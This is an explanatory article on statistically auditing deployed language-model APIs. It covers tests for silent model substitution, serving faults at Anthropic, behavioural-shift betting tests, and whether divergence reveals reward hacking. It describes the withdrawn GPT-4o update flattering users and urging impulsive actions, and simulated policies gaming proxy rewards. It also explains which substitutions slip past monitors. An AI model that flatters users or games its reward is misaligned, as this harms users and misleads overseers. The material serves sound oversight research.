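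An hourly test with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only if the test statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected models with public weights. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. One alarm, at the provider Chutes, was probably trivial because the probabilities were the same and only the text of the tokens had changed.

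Checking only the first token has drawbacks. A provider could shorten its answers at busy times without affecting that token. Providers can also refuse requests this small, and in September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter.

Most endpoints return no log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) tests these endpoints with "border inputs", which are prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If one token's raw score exceeds the other's by $g$, the model picks it over the other with probability $1/(1+e^{-g/T})$ at temperature $T$. If a small change to the weights turns a tie into a lead of 0.01, the leading token's share at temperature 1 rises only from 50% to 50.25%, which would take tens of thousands of samples to detect. At temperature 0.001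 it rises to 99.995%, so an answer that used to alternate between the two tokens is now almost always the same.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. Rounding and server noise make exact ties common, although in theory they should never happen. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later compares three new answers to each with that record. The auditor uses several prompts because three answers to a single evenly balanced prompt will all agree a quarter of the time by chance.

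On TinyChange, this test reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year of hourly checks. The MMD test cost $67 to reach 0.88, even at temperature 0. Border inputs were found for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found a lasting change in eight. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these changes, stating that on 29 January the provider redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B. This confirmation is better evidence than the log-probability study has for any of its 37 alarms.

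### Why honest services fail the tests

The same weights can give different answers on different machines. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. If each sum is rounded to three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 4 + 4 + 1,000 gives 1,010. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other users' requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B received the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and gave 80 different outputs.

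Zhu and colleagues ran identical weights on two kinds of Nvidia chip. The rank test flagged a difference 6% to 9% of the time and the MMD test 8% to 14%, although the intended false alarm rate was 5%. Formatting differences can cause more false alarms than differences in arithmetic. When Zhu's team tested Mistral 7B as served by Hugging Face, the MMD test flagged a difference every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each reply, which misaligned the characters. With the space restored, the rate fell to 21%. Cai and colleagues also measured large MMD values between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and concluded that nobody can fully trust the test.

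Providers also choose settings they rarely document, such as the temperature, a default system prompt, or a penalty on repeated words. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as legitimate ways to serve a model, so its test has to pass a service if any acceptable combination of settings could explain the service's replies.

The test uses each token's surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of its probability under the declared model. The auditor runs the declared model over a reply, adds up how far the surprisals exceed their expected values, and divides the total by the standard deviation the model predicts. In the cleaning-products example, surprisal under the reference model has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.68. "Yes" has a surprisal of 3.00, so it scores (3.00 − 0.75) / 0.68 = 3.3.

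Next, the auditor finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This corrects for settings that make all the replies a little more or less surprising. Individual replies that look odd at any temperature still stand out, and the test counts those that score above 3.

To decide how many odd replies are too many, the auditor runs the declared model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For each combination, the auditor finds the number of odd replies that only 5% of batches exceed. The highest of these numbers is the threshold. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, it was 7 out of 200.

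Mei and colleagues ran this test on 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, and none had a false-positive rate above 6.9%. But when the calibration set left out repetition and similar penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits on short replies. One provider that openly adds its own system prompt still failed 79% of audits on short replies and 99% on long ones. Those failures are false alarms unless the customer is paying for the bare model. Endpoints with 4-bit weights passed on short replies, so a customer who objects to quantization would need a different calibration set.

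### When only part of the traffic changes

A provider may send only some requests to a cheaper model. If a fraction $\rho$ of the replies come from the substitute, every difference in probability is multiplied by $\rho$. The MMD depends on squared differences, so with 10% substitution it falls to a hundredth of its full value, and the auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many replies for the same statistical power.

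Counting odd replies is less affected, because one very unlikely reply stands out however many ordinary ones surround it. With 10% substitution, about 20 of 200 replies come from the substitute, and Mei and colleagues' test flags a change if only eight replies are odd. With 5%, about ten come from the substitute, so nearly all of them would have to look odd. The table shows the test's power with 200 requests, a declared model of Qwen3.8-27B, and replies of up to 400 tokens.

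| Substitute | 5% of traffic | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model that is cheaper to run | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The most closely related model is the hardest to detect. Serving conditions also matter a lot, as the last row shows, because the same old release is almost undetectable when served from another platform. Sending more requests did not help in that case, since power was still at most 0.07 with 400 requests.

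When Mei and colleagues calibrated the MMD and rank tests on the same range of settings, neither had any power against 10% substitution on short replies. This result comes from adapted versions of the tests, run by the developers of a competing test, API-TAIL, but it makes sense. A threshold loose enough to allow for every honest temperature and system prompt makes a small change in the average reply hard to detect. API-TAIL also lost all its power in three of the four set-ups when they removed the temperature adjustment.

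One audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on a GPU, but it requires the full weights of the declared model. Scoring long replies with only the top 20 log-probabilities reduced statistical power from 0.69 to 0.08, because the tokens that reveal a substitute usually rank below the top 20.

### Repeating the computation

If the provider cooperates, an auditor can check individual tokens. Sampling software gets its randomness from a seed, a number that determines every later "random" draw. One common sampling method adds a random amount to each token's raw score and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor who has the weights, sampling code and seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same token. Karvonen and colleagues, a group that includes an Anthropic employee, call this check Token-DiFR, for "divergence from reference".

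Suppose the seed produces the random amounts in the second column for the cleaning-products question. Log-probabilities serve as the raw scores.

| Token | Random amount | Total under the reference | Total under the deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.10 | −0.26 | −0.41 |
| "It" | 0.30 | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| "Yes" | 1.90 | −1.10 | 0.00 |

The service returns "Yes", but the auditor's calculation gives "No". The score for this token is the difference between their values in the reference column, 0.84. If the tokens matched, the score would be zero. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest machines, where rounding causes a few mismatches but more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

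With this method, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. Lower precision in the model's working memory of earlier tokens took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The standard version of the test missed a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 for one model, Qwen3-30B, when the auditor had to allow for several kinds of hardware. For the same model, switching to other legitimate serving software caused gaps about as large as those from the reduced-precision memory. Karvonen and colleagues left that software out of their main honest baseline and say that users must decide which differences count as noise.

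A second version compares compressed copies of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to make a prediction. It detects 4-bit weights from two tokens. The provider has to record and send the extra data, and the check covers only the model's calculations, not whether the text was sampled honestly.

At temperature 0 the auditor needs no seed, so an outsider can check any model with public weights. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues did this for five providers of Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts each. Groq came close to the full-precision reference, and SiliconFlow matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further away. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. The check doesn't show how a provider handles requests at other temperatures.

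Developers of open models also have a reason to check the companies that host them, since a badly served copy harms the model's reputation. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a vendor verifier for its model Kimi K2. Karvonen and colleagues report that it compares coarse statistics about tool calls (the structured requests through which a model uses other software), and that some vendors reached only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference implementation. Such a score can't prove that a vendor runs the right weights, but a customer building an agent may care more about broken tool calls than about a small shift in probabilities.

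### Resold models

Some services resell access to well-known models without documenting where the requests go. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls them shadow APIs and identifies 17, of which 15 were run by individuals without a verifiable identity. The 17 services had been used in 187 research papers, often by authors in countries where the official services are unavailable.

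Zhang and colleagues examined eight models at each of three popular services. They used a fingerprinting tool, LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Three more endpoints matched the advertised model, but the distance between their answers and that model's known answers was unusually large.

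Zhang and colleagues also ran the MMD test. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three resellers passed on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the fingerprinting tool identified the right model each time. But on questions from a medical licensing exam, the resellers averaged 37.0%, while the official service scored 83.8%. All three resellers also failed the MMD test on two sets of harmful requests. They warn that passing the test does not prove that a service is faithfully serving the model, because the test covers only the samples used and the service can change its supplier the next day.

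To measure error rates, they set up six endpoints, three honest and three serving a substitute model. The MMD test missed the substitute 18.7% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 4.7% of the time. If half the endpoints in a market were dishonest, about 16% of those that passed the test would be serving the wrong model. The fingerprinting tool missed 5%, but it can only recognise models in its database, and it was not designed to find small changes to the correct model.

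### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's servers made its Claude models give worse answers, although no one had changed the weights. Anthropic's own account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), dates the first fault to 5 August, when some requests began to go to the wrong servers. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. The other two faults were a configuration error that corrupted output and a compiler error in the step that selects the most likely tokens. Symptoms included Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions and obvious syntax errors in code.

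FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* shows that Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. The correction did not reach Amazon Bedrock customers until 18 September. Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September that it had found the causes of the reported problems. It marked the incident as resolved on 17 September.

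Claude's weights are secret and it returns no log-probabilities, which rules out most of the tests for an outsider.

| Test | What it needs | Could an outsider run it on Claude? |
|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Repeated replies, and others from before the fault | Yes |
| Border inputs | Replies at temperature 0, and others from before the fault | Yes, if Claude has border inputs |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | No |
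| Rank test, API-TAIL | Weights of the declared model | No |
| Token-DiFR | Weights, sampling code and seed | No |

Even the two available tests would probably have missed the routing fault. With 16% of requests affected, the MMD is about a fortieth of its value when all requests are affected, so an audit would need about forty times as many replies, all collected within the worst hour. Border inputs would probably miss the fault too, because an alarm in the live study required an average total variation distance above 0.5 for at least four days, and a fault in 16% of requests can add at most 0.16 to that distance. That study also left out expensive endpoints, so nobody knows how common border inputs are on models like Sonnet 4.

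The compiler error would have been easier to catch. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it systematically kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. At temperature 0, a question with one obvious answer should get the same first token almost every time, so a wrong token from an affected server would stand out. An outsider could have run this check for a few cents a day, if enough requests reached those servers. Stray Thai characters are even easier to detect, because a script can search for them in replies to English prompts.

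Anthropic itself had the weights and could have replayed its own traffic. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a comparable fault, in which the software picked 1% of tokens at random from the few that the model ranked most likely. Token-DiFR detected the fault in Llama 3.1 8B from modest samples. In Qwen3-30B, the plain average missed the mildest form, but a version that counted only the largest gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. The reference would have to run on hardware without the same error. Anthropic had such hardware because it serves Claude on Amazon, Nvidia and Google chips, although rounding differences between the three would raise the detection threshold.

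In practice, the warning came from users. This happened again in the spring of 2026, when customers complained for weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the company published another postmortem. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions by then and others felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

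## How can a test allow harmless change and still flag harmful change?

In the year after GPT-4o launched in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these focused on personality and helpfulness, so they were meant to change the model's replies. A good test for any change would have raised an alarm each time. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update that flattered users and urged them to act on impulse. The test would have given nobody a reason to stop that update, because it would have raised an alarm for the others too.

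A more useful test measures a property that people care about and permits a stated amount of change in it.

### Betting on behaviour scores

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test of this kind that needs only black-box access. The auditor sends each prompt to both the reference and the deployed model, and a classifier gives each reply a behaviour score. The auditor then bets imaginary money against the claim that the two score distributions are within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each other. The stake starts at $W_0=1$, and after each prompt it becomes

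$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi_{t-1}(b_t)-\phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where $b_t$ is the score of the reference's reply and $b'_t$ the score of the deployed model's. The betting function $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns to give high values to scores typical of the reference and low values to scores typical of the deployed model. It trains only on earlier prompts, so the bet is fixed before the new scores arrive. Its values stay strictly between −½ and ½, so the stake can never fall to zero. The test raises an alarm when the stake reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate the auditor will accept.

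Suppose $\phi$ is 0.05 for a toxicity score of 0.1 and −0.20 for a score of 0.6. If the reference's reply scores 0.1 and the deployed model's scores 0.6, the stake grows by a factor of 1.25 before the division by $e^{\varepsilon}$. If the scores are swapped, the factor is 0.75. Two identical models produce both orders equally often, so the average factor is 1 and the auditor can't expect to make money.

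The tolerance limits the distance between the two models' score distributions, defined as the largest gap between their average values of $\phi$ that any allowed network could produce. This distance never exceeds the total variation distance between the same distributions. It can also reflect changes that don't affect the average score. For example, a model whose replies all score 0.1 has the same average toxicity as one for which 90% of replies score 0 and 10% score 1.

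If the distance is within the tolerance, the numerator averages at most $1+\varepsilon$, which is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the stake doesn't grow on average. Suppose 1,000 auditors each start with one euro, test a model that has stayed within the tolerance, and stop if they reach 20 euros. On average they hold at most 1,000 euros between them, so on average at most 50 of them can have reached 20. By this argument, known as Ville's inequality, a threshold of 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, even if the auditor checks after every prompt.

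An ordinary statistical test guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5% only when the auditor runs it once, on a sample whose size was chosen in advance. Richter and colleagues repeated one such test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, after every 25 prompts, up to 4,000. It raised false alarms in two of 24 runs (8.3%) for each of two models and in none for a third. The betting test raised a false alarm in one of 24 runs (4.2%) for one model and in none for the other two. These counts are so small that the mathematical proof is a much better reason to trust the betting test than this comparison.

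The next table shows how the tolerance delays an alarm when $\alpha$ is 0.05 and every prompt would multiply the stake by 1.02 without a tolerance.

| Tolerance | Factor per prompt | Prompts until the stake reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0200 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 1.0099 | 306 |
| 0.015 | 1.0048 | 624 |
| 0.02 | 0.9998 | Never |

The test can miss a change larger than its tolerance. In the cleaning-products example, suppose the classifier scores the unsafe answer "Yes" as 1 and the others as 0. The share of unsafe answers rises from 5% to 15%, a distance of almost 0.10. The best betting function multiplies the stake by 1.54 when only the deployed model gives the unsafe answer and by 0.46 when only the reference does. The stake then grows by about 2.9% per prompt, and with no tolerance the alarm comes after about 105 prompts. But with any tolerance above 0.0285 the stake tends to shrink, so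 an alarm is unlikely however long the auditor waits. Richter and colleagues guarantee eventual detection only if the stake grows fast enough, and no betting function can meet that condition at such a tolerance.

### What the test detected

In the first experiments, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to zero. They removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 1.1 7B by fine-tuning them on 50,000 unsafe answers, which gave ten altered checkpoints of each model. Perspective API, an automatic rater, scored the toxicity of their replies to prompts from a dataset built for studying toxic text. Within 2,000 samples, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer samples for the more distant ones. When both sets of replies came from the same model with different random seeds, the false-positive rate stayed below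 5%. These conditions favoured the test because the fine-tuning, prompts and score all concerned offensive or harmful text.

For the next experiments, the researchers set the tolerance to the distance produced by a change they considered acceptable. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings, including raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, gave a distance of 0.0038. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as turning code into text. Average toxicity rose in all five versions, and one became more toxic than a Llama 3 model deliberately trained to refuse less. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the test detected all five versions in every run.

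The test flagged each version less often as the tolerance rose towards that version's estimated distance from the original. Richter and colleagues estimate distances from the betting factors themselves, which may be why their results don't show the gap in the cleaning-products example. For one version, the test raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerances that should have permitted the change. If the false-positive rate were really 5%, three or more alarms would occur about 12% of the time, so this could be chance.

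They also tested translation into and out of English, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. This time they set the tolerance to the distance between Llama 3 with a plain prompt and Llama 3 with worked examples in its prompt, then compared the plainly prompted Llama 3 with Aya-23, a multilingual model.

| | Llama 3 8B and Aya-23-8B | Llama 3 70B and Aya-23-35B |
|---|---|---|
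| Llama 3, plain prompt | 0.168 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3, worked examples | 0.177 | 0.121 |
| Aya-23 | 0.297 | 0.123 |
| Tolerance | 0.0072 | 0.0604 |
| Result | Alarm in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples | No alarm in 10 runs of up to 600 samples |

With the smaller models, the test flagged an improvement. It treats better and worse scores alike, so the tolerance only separates small changes from large ones, and someone still has to determine which large changes are harmful. With the larger models, the test missed a 55% rise in the score because worked examples had raised Llama 3 70B's score almost as much. A tolerance chosen this way depends on how sensitive a model is to its prompt, which has little to do with how much change its users would accept. The estimated distance between two toxicity distributions also kept rising as Richter and colleagues added data, so the tolerance depends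 on the sample size used to set it.

### Alarms only for harm

An auditor who knows which direction of change is harmful can use a one-sided test. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes one for a fixed model whose inputs change, but the same method can compare two models. The auditor first chooses a loss, such as 1 for a wrong or unsafe answer and 0 for any other, and computes an upper limit on the reference's average loss from a fixed sample. With each new reply, the auditor updates a lower limit on the deployed model's average loss, using a formula that allows continuous checking. The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance. The test therefore treats an improvement as harmless, and the tolerance is in units people understand, such as five percentage points of accuracy.

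The absence of an alarm is still ambiguous, because it can mean that nothing is wrong or that the evidence is too weak. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applies a betting test to simulated services that diverted 30% of requests. The test stopped after an average of 28 queries when the substitute was a different-sized model from the same family. When only the temperature changed, it raised an alarm within 200 queries in less than 1% of runs. The paper treats runs without an alarm as indeterminate.

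*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) adds a way to certify that the loss has risen by less than the tolerance. If the old and new versions give the same answer to a question, they are both right or both wrong. So if they disagree on 3% of questions, accuracy can't have fallen by more than three points, and an auditor with a tolerance of five points doesn't need to know any of the correct answers. When disagreement is more common, people check a sample of the disagreements. In replays of 785 pairs of model versions, the method certified 56% of harmless updates without any human labels. When labels were needed, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling random questions. The method suits multiple-choice answers and categories, and Balachandran excludes open-ended text that needs a judge.

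*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses a second language model to predict which version of the model answered correctly, and people then label selected prompts. A betting test decides whether accuracy improved, worsened or stayed within the tolerance. In simulations with 3,000 prompts and a tolerance of five points, the test took 23 to 159 labels when the two versions gave the same final answer to 85% of the prompts. It took 128 to 1,535 labels when their answers always differed, as free-text answers usually do.

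Skipping the prompts on which the judge is confident increases the total number of labels needed. The judge could still be wrong about them, and the bettor would lose so much from one such error that every bet has to stay small. In the hardest simulated case, a standard rule that mostly skips these prompts needed 1,426 labels with a 93.3% accurate judge and 2,743 with a 99.9% accurate one.

A long period without change makes a later change harder to detect. Suppose an auditor runs Richter's test with a tolerance of 0.01 on a model that stays the same for 1,000 prompts. Even if the auditor bets nothing, dividing the stake by $e^{0.01}$ after each prompt reduces it from 1 to 0.00005. If the model then changes as in the earlier table, the alarm comes about 1,330 prompts after the change instead of 306. Tests based on a running average, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of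 Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), have a similar problem. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 15% after 10,000 replies, the average since launch takes another 2,500 replies to rise by two percentage points.

The remedy is to open a new account with a stake of 1 at every prompt and add up the balances. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea. The guarantee is weaker because an unchanged model will eventually cause a false alarm, but the average wait for one is at least as many prompts as the threshold. With a threshold of 10,000, that is at least 10,000 prompts. If a change makes each account grow by 2% per prompt, the alarm comes within 267 prompts at the same threshold.

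### Behaviours that nobody scored

The main objection to all these tests is that they cover only the behaviours someone chose to score. A toxicity audit, for example, would miss a wrong drug dose stated politely.

The simplest response is to score more behaviours. Extra scores take little additional work because they can use the same replies, although the prompts have to be able to provoke every behaviour on the list. An auditor running 20 tests side by side can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by raising each threshold from 20 to 400. At 2% growth per prompt, an alarm then takes 303 prompts instead of 152, so testing 20 times as many behaviours takes only about twice as many prompts. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) discusses ways to merge such tests into one. For example, the auditor can average the 20 stakes and raise an alarm when the average reaches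 20. This is never slower than using separate thresholds of 400, and it is faster when several behaviours change together. However, separate tests can each have their own tolerance, which Richter and colleagues' combined version doesn't allow.

Imperfect scores can help too. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores, detection took more samples but eventually reached the same rate. They argue that even a score only loosely related to the real concern may change when the behaviour does, though it may also change for unrelated reasons. They acknowledge that prompts and replies alone may not be enough to build a good score for deception or for deliberately doing badly on a test. They also say their test isn't designed to find backdoors, which appear only on particular inputs.

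The monitor can also learn what to score. In the system that Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues built, a language model reads the texts so far and proposes yes/no questions about what may have changed. The monitor then bets on the answers for the next text. Since each bet uses only past texts, the limit on false alarms still holds approximately, and it held in their experiments with as few as 30 texts from before the change. In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The monitor found the right question by itself and raised the alarm sooner than a monitor given a description of the change in advance.

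They also tried it on a real update at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI system drafts clinical notes and doctors edit them. The learning monitors detected the update much faster than monitors with fixed scores. Their learned questions showed that doctors were restructuring the notes less and deleting less unnecessary material, and rheumatologists confirmed that the notes had improved. The monitors had therefore flagged a harmless change, as any test with no tolerance would. But the staff could use the learned questions to see what had changed and judge whether it was harmful. The staff still had to rule out a change in the doctors' own habits, because the monitor uses data from live work instead of a fixed set of prompts.

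### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that OpenAI withdrew reached all of ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. It was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's account of the incident lists the checks it ran before launch.

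| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users; also questions about suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some said it felt "slightly" off |

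None of the checks scored sycophancy. Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The update's training had also included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so good ratings in the trial were weak evidence.

The methods in this section would have helped only with the right score. A toxicity score would probably have missed the problem, since flattery is polite. A two-sided test on user ratings might have raised an alarm, but the change would have looked like an improvement. OpenAI needed a score for sycophantic replies and a set of prompts that invite them, such as messages announcing a reckless plan. Fortune (2025) mentions another sign that is easy to score, where the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objects. With the previous GPT-4o as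 the reference and no tolerance, Richter's test would need about 105 prompts to detect an increase in sycophantic replies from 5% to 15%. OpenAI hasn't published the real rates, but users noticed the change within two days, so it was probably large enough to detect with a few hundred prompts before launch.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agrees that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* he also asks what the tests would have shown. A comparison with the previous version shows only whether the problem got worse, and OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. If the old version already flattered users, an equally bad update would pass. Small increases can also accumulate. If five updates each add two percentage points of sycophantic replies, and each is compared only with the one before, all five pass a three-point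 tolerance even though the total increase is ten points. To catch both problems, the auditor has to keep the same accepted version as the reference and also set an absolute limit.

An alarm also has to affect the decision to launch. Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong, but the company launched the update anyway because users in the trial liked it. It has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good and the evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's impression.

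## Does divergence reveal reward hacking?

Measuring divergence from a reference model does not require choosing in advance which behaviours to look for, so in principle it could also reveal reward hacks that nobody has anticipated. A behaviour score could have caught the flattery in the withdrawn GPT-4o update only if somebody had thought to score flattery.

### The first direct test

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this idea on simulated control tasks. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, uses two simulators.

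In the traffic simulator, a policy controls a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In one task, a car has to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is average speed. Small neural networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp. The highway cars far outnumber it and no longer have to brake, so average speed goes up while the passengers on the ramp stay stuck.

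In the COVID simulator, a policy tightens, loosens or keeps social-distancing rules each day for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The true reward counts health, economic and political harms, but the proxy leaves out the political ones. Policies with larger networks impose restrictions early, before hospitals show signs of an outbreak. This keeps both infections and average restrictions low, but real citizens might not accept it. In both examples the bad behaviour appeared suddenly at a certain network size, so the trend among smaller networks did not predict it.

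For each task, Pan and colleagues chose a small or medium-sized network with an acceptable true reward as the trusted policy, which plays the part of the reference model. They trained other networks of various sizes, and one of them labelled each network acceptable or problematic according to its true reward. They dropped the ambiguous cases. A detector then had to separate the two groups without seeing the true reward. It works as follows:

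1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator, five times for traffic or 32 times for COVID.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every day in COVID, take the situation the unknown policy has reached and find the probabilities that both policies give to each possible action there.
3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Use the mean of these distances over the run as the policy's score, or else their range.

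The trusted policy never controls the simulator. This matters because a policy that parks its car on the ramp reaches situations the trusted policy would rarely reach on its own. Summing exact divergences along a deployed language model's own replies follows the same design.

The table gives each detector's AUC for telling problematic policies from acceptable ones. As before, 0.5 is guessing.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
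|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals wrongly weighted | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| COVID, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector fell below 0.6 on at least one task, and the good results come from very few policies. The bottleneck task has nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones. The mean Jensen–Shannon detector correctly ordered 24 of the 27 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. A random ranking would do at least that well about 3% of the time, and would match or beat the 0.810 in the first row 9% of the time.

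The mean Jensen–Shannon detector performed close to chance on the task where cars stop on the ramp, even though stopping is an obvious change in behavior. The trusted policy in that task was a network with only four hidden units, and better networks that merged properly may have differed from it as much as the hacking ones did. In the COVID task, the range worked well and the mean didn't. Perhaps the policies agreed on most days and disagreed sharply when the early restrictions began, which an average over 200 days would hide. But the range did badly on a traffic task where the mean did fairly well, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which to use.

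### One divergence, two sides of a peak

Polynomaly compares finished policies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as a language model moves away from its starting point.

The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. They treated this model's score as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They optimised a language model against each proxy with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, and separately with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ replies and returns the one with the highest proxy score without changing the weights.

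Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's average true reward to zero. These formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. In both formulas the true reward rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

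Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning with one of two proxies. Both have $\alpha=1$, but $\beta$ is 0.5 for the worse proxy and 0.4 for the better one.

| Divergence | True reward with the worse proxy | True reward with the better proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nats | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 12 nats | 1.31 | 1.74 |
| 40 nats | 0.49 | 1.66 |
| 100 nats | −1.51 | 0.79 |

The true reward peaks at 7.4 nats with the worse proxy and at 20.1 nats with the better one. At 12 nats, it is therefore falling for a model trained on the worse proxy and rising for one trained on the better proxy. With the worse proxy, the true reward is the same at 4 nats as at 12, though further training would raise it at 4 and lower it at 12. To locate the peak, the auditor needs $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and fitting them requires measurements of the true reward, which would show the fall directly.

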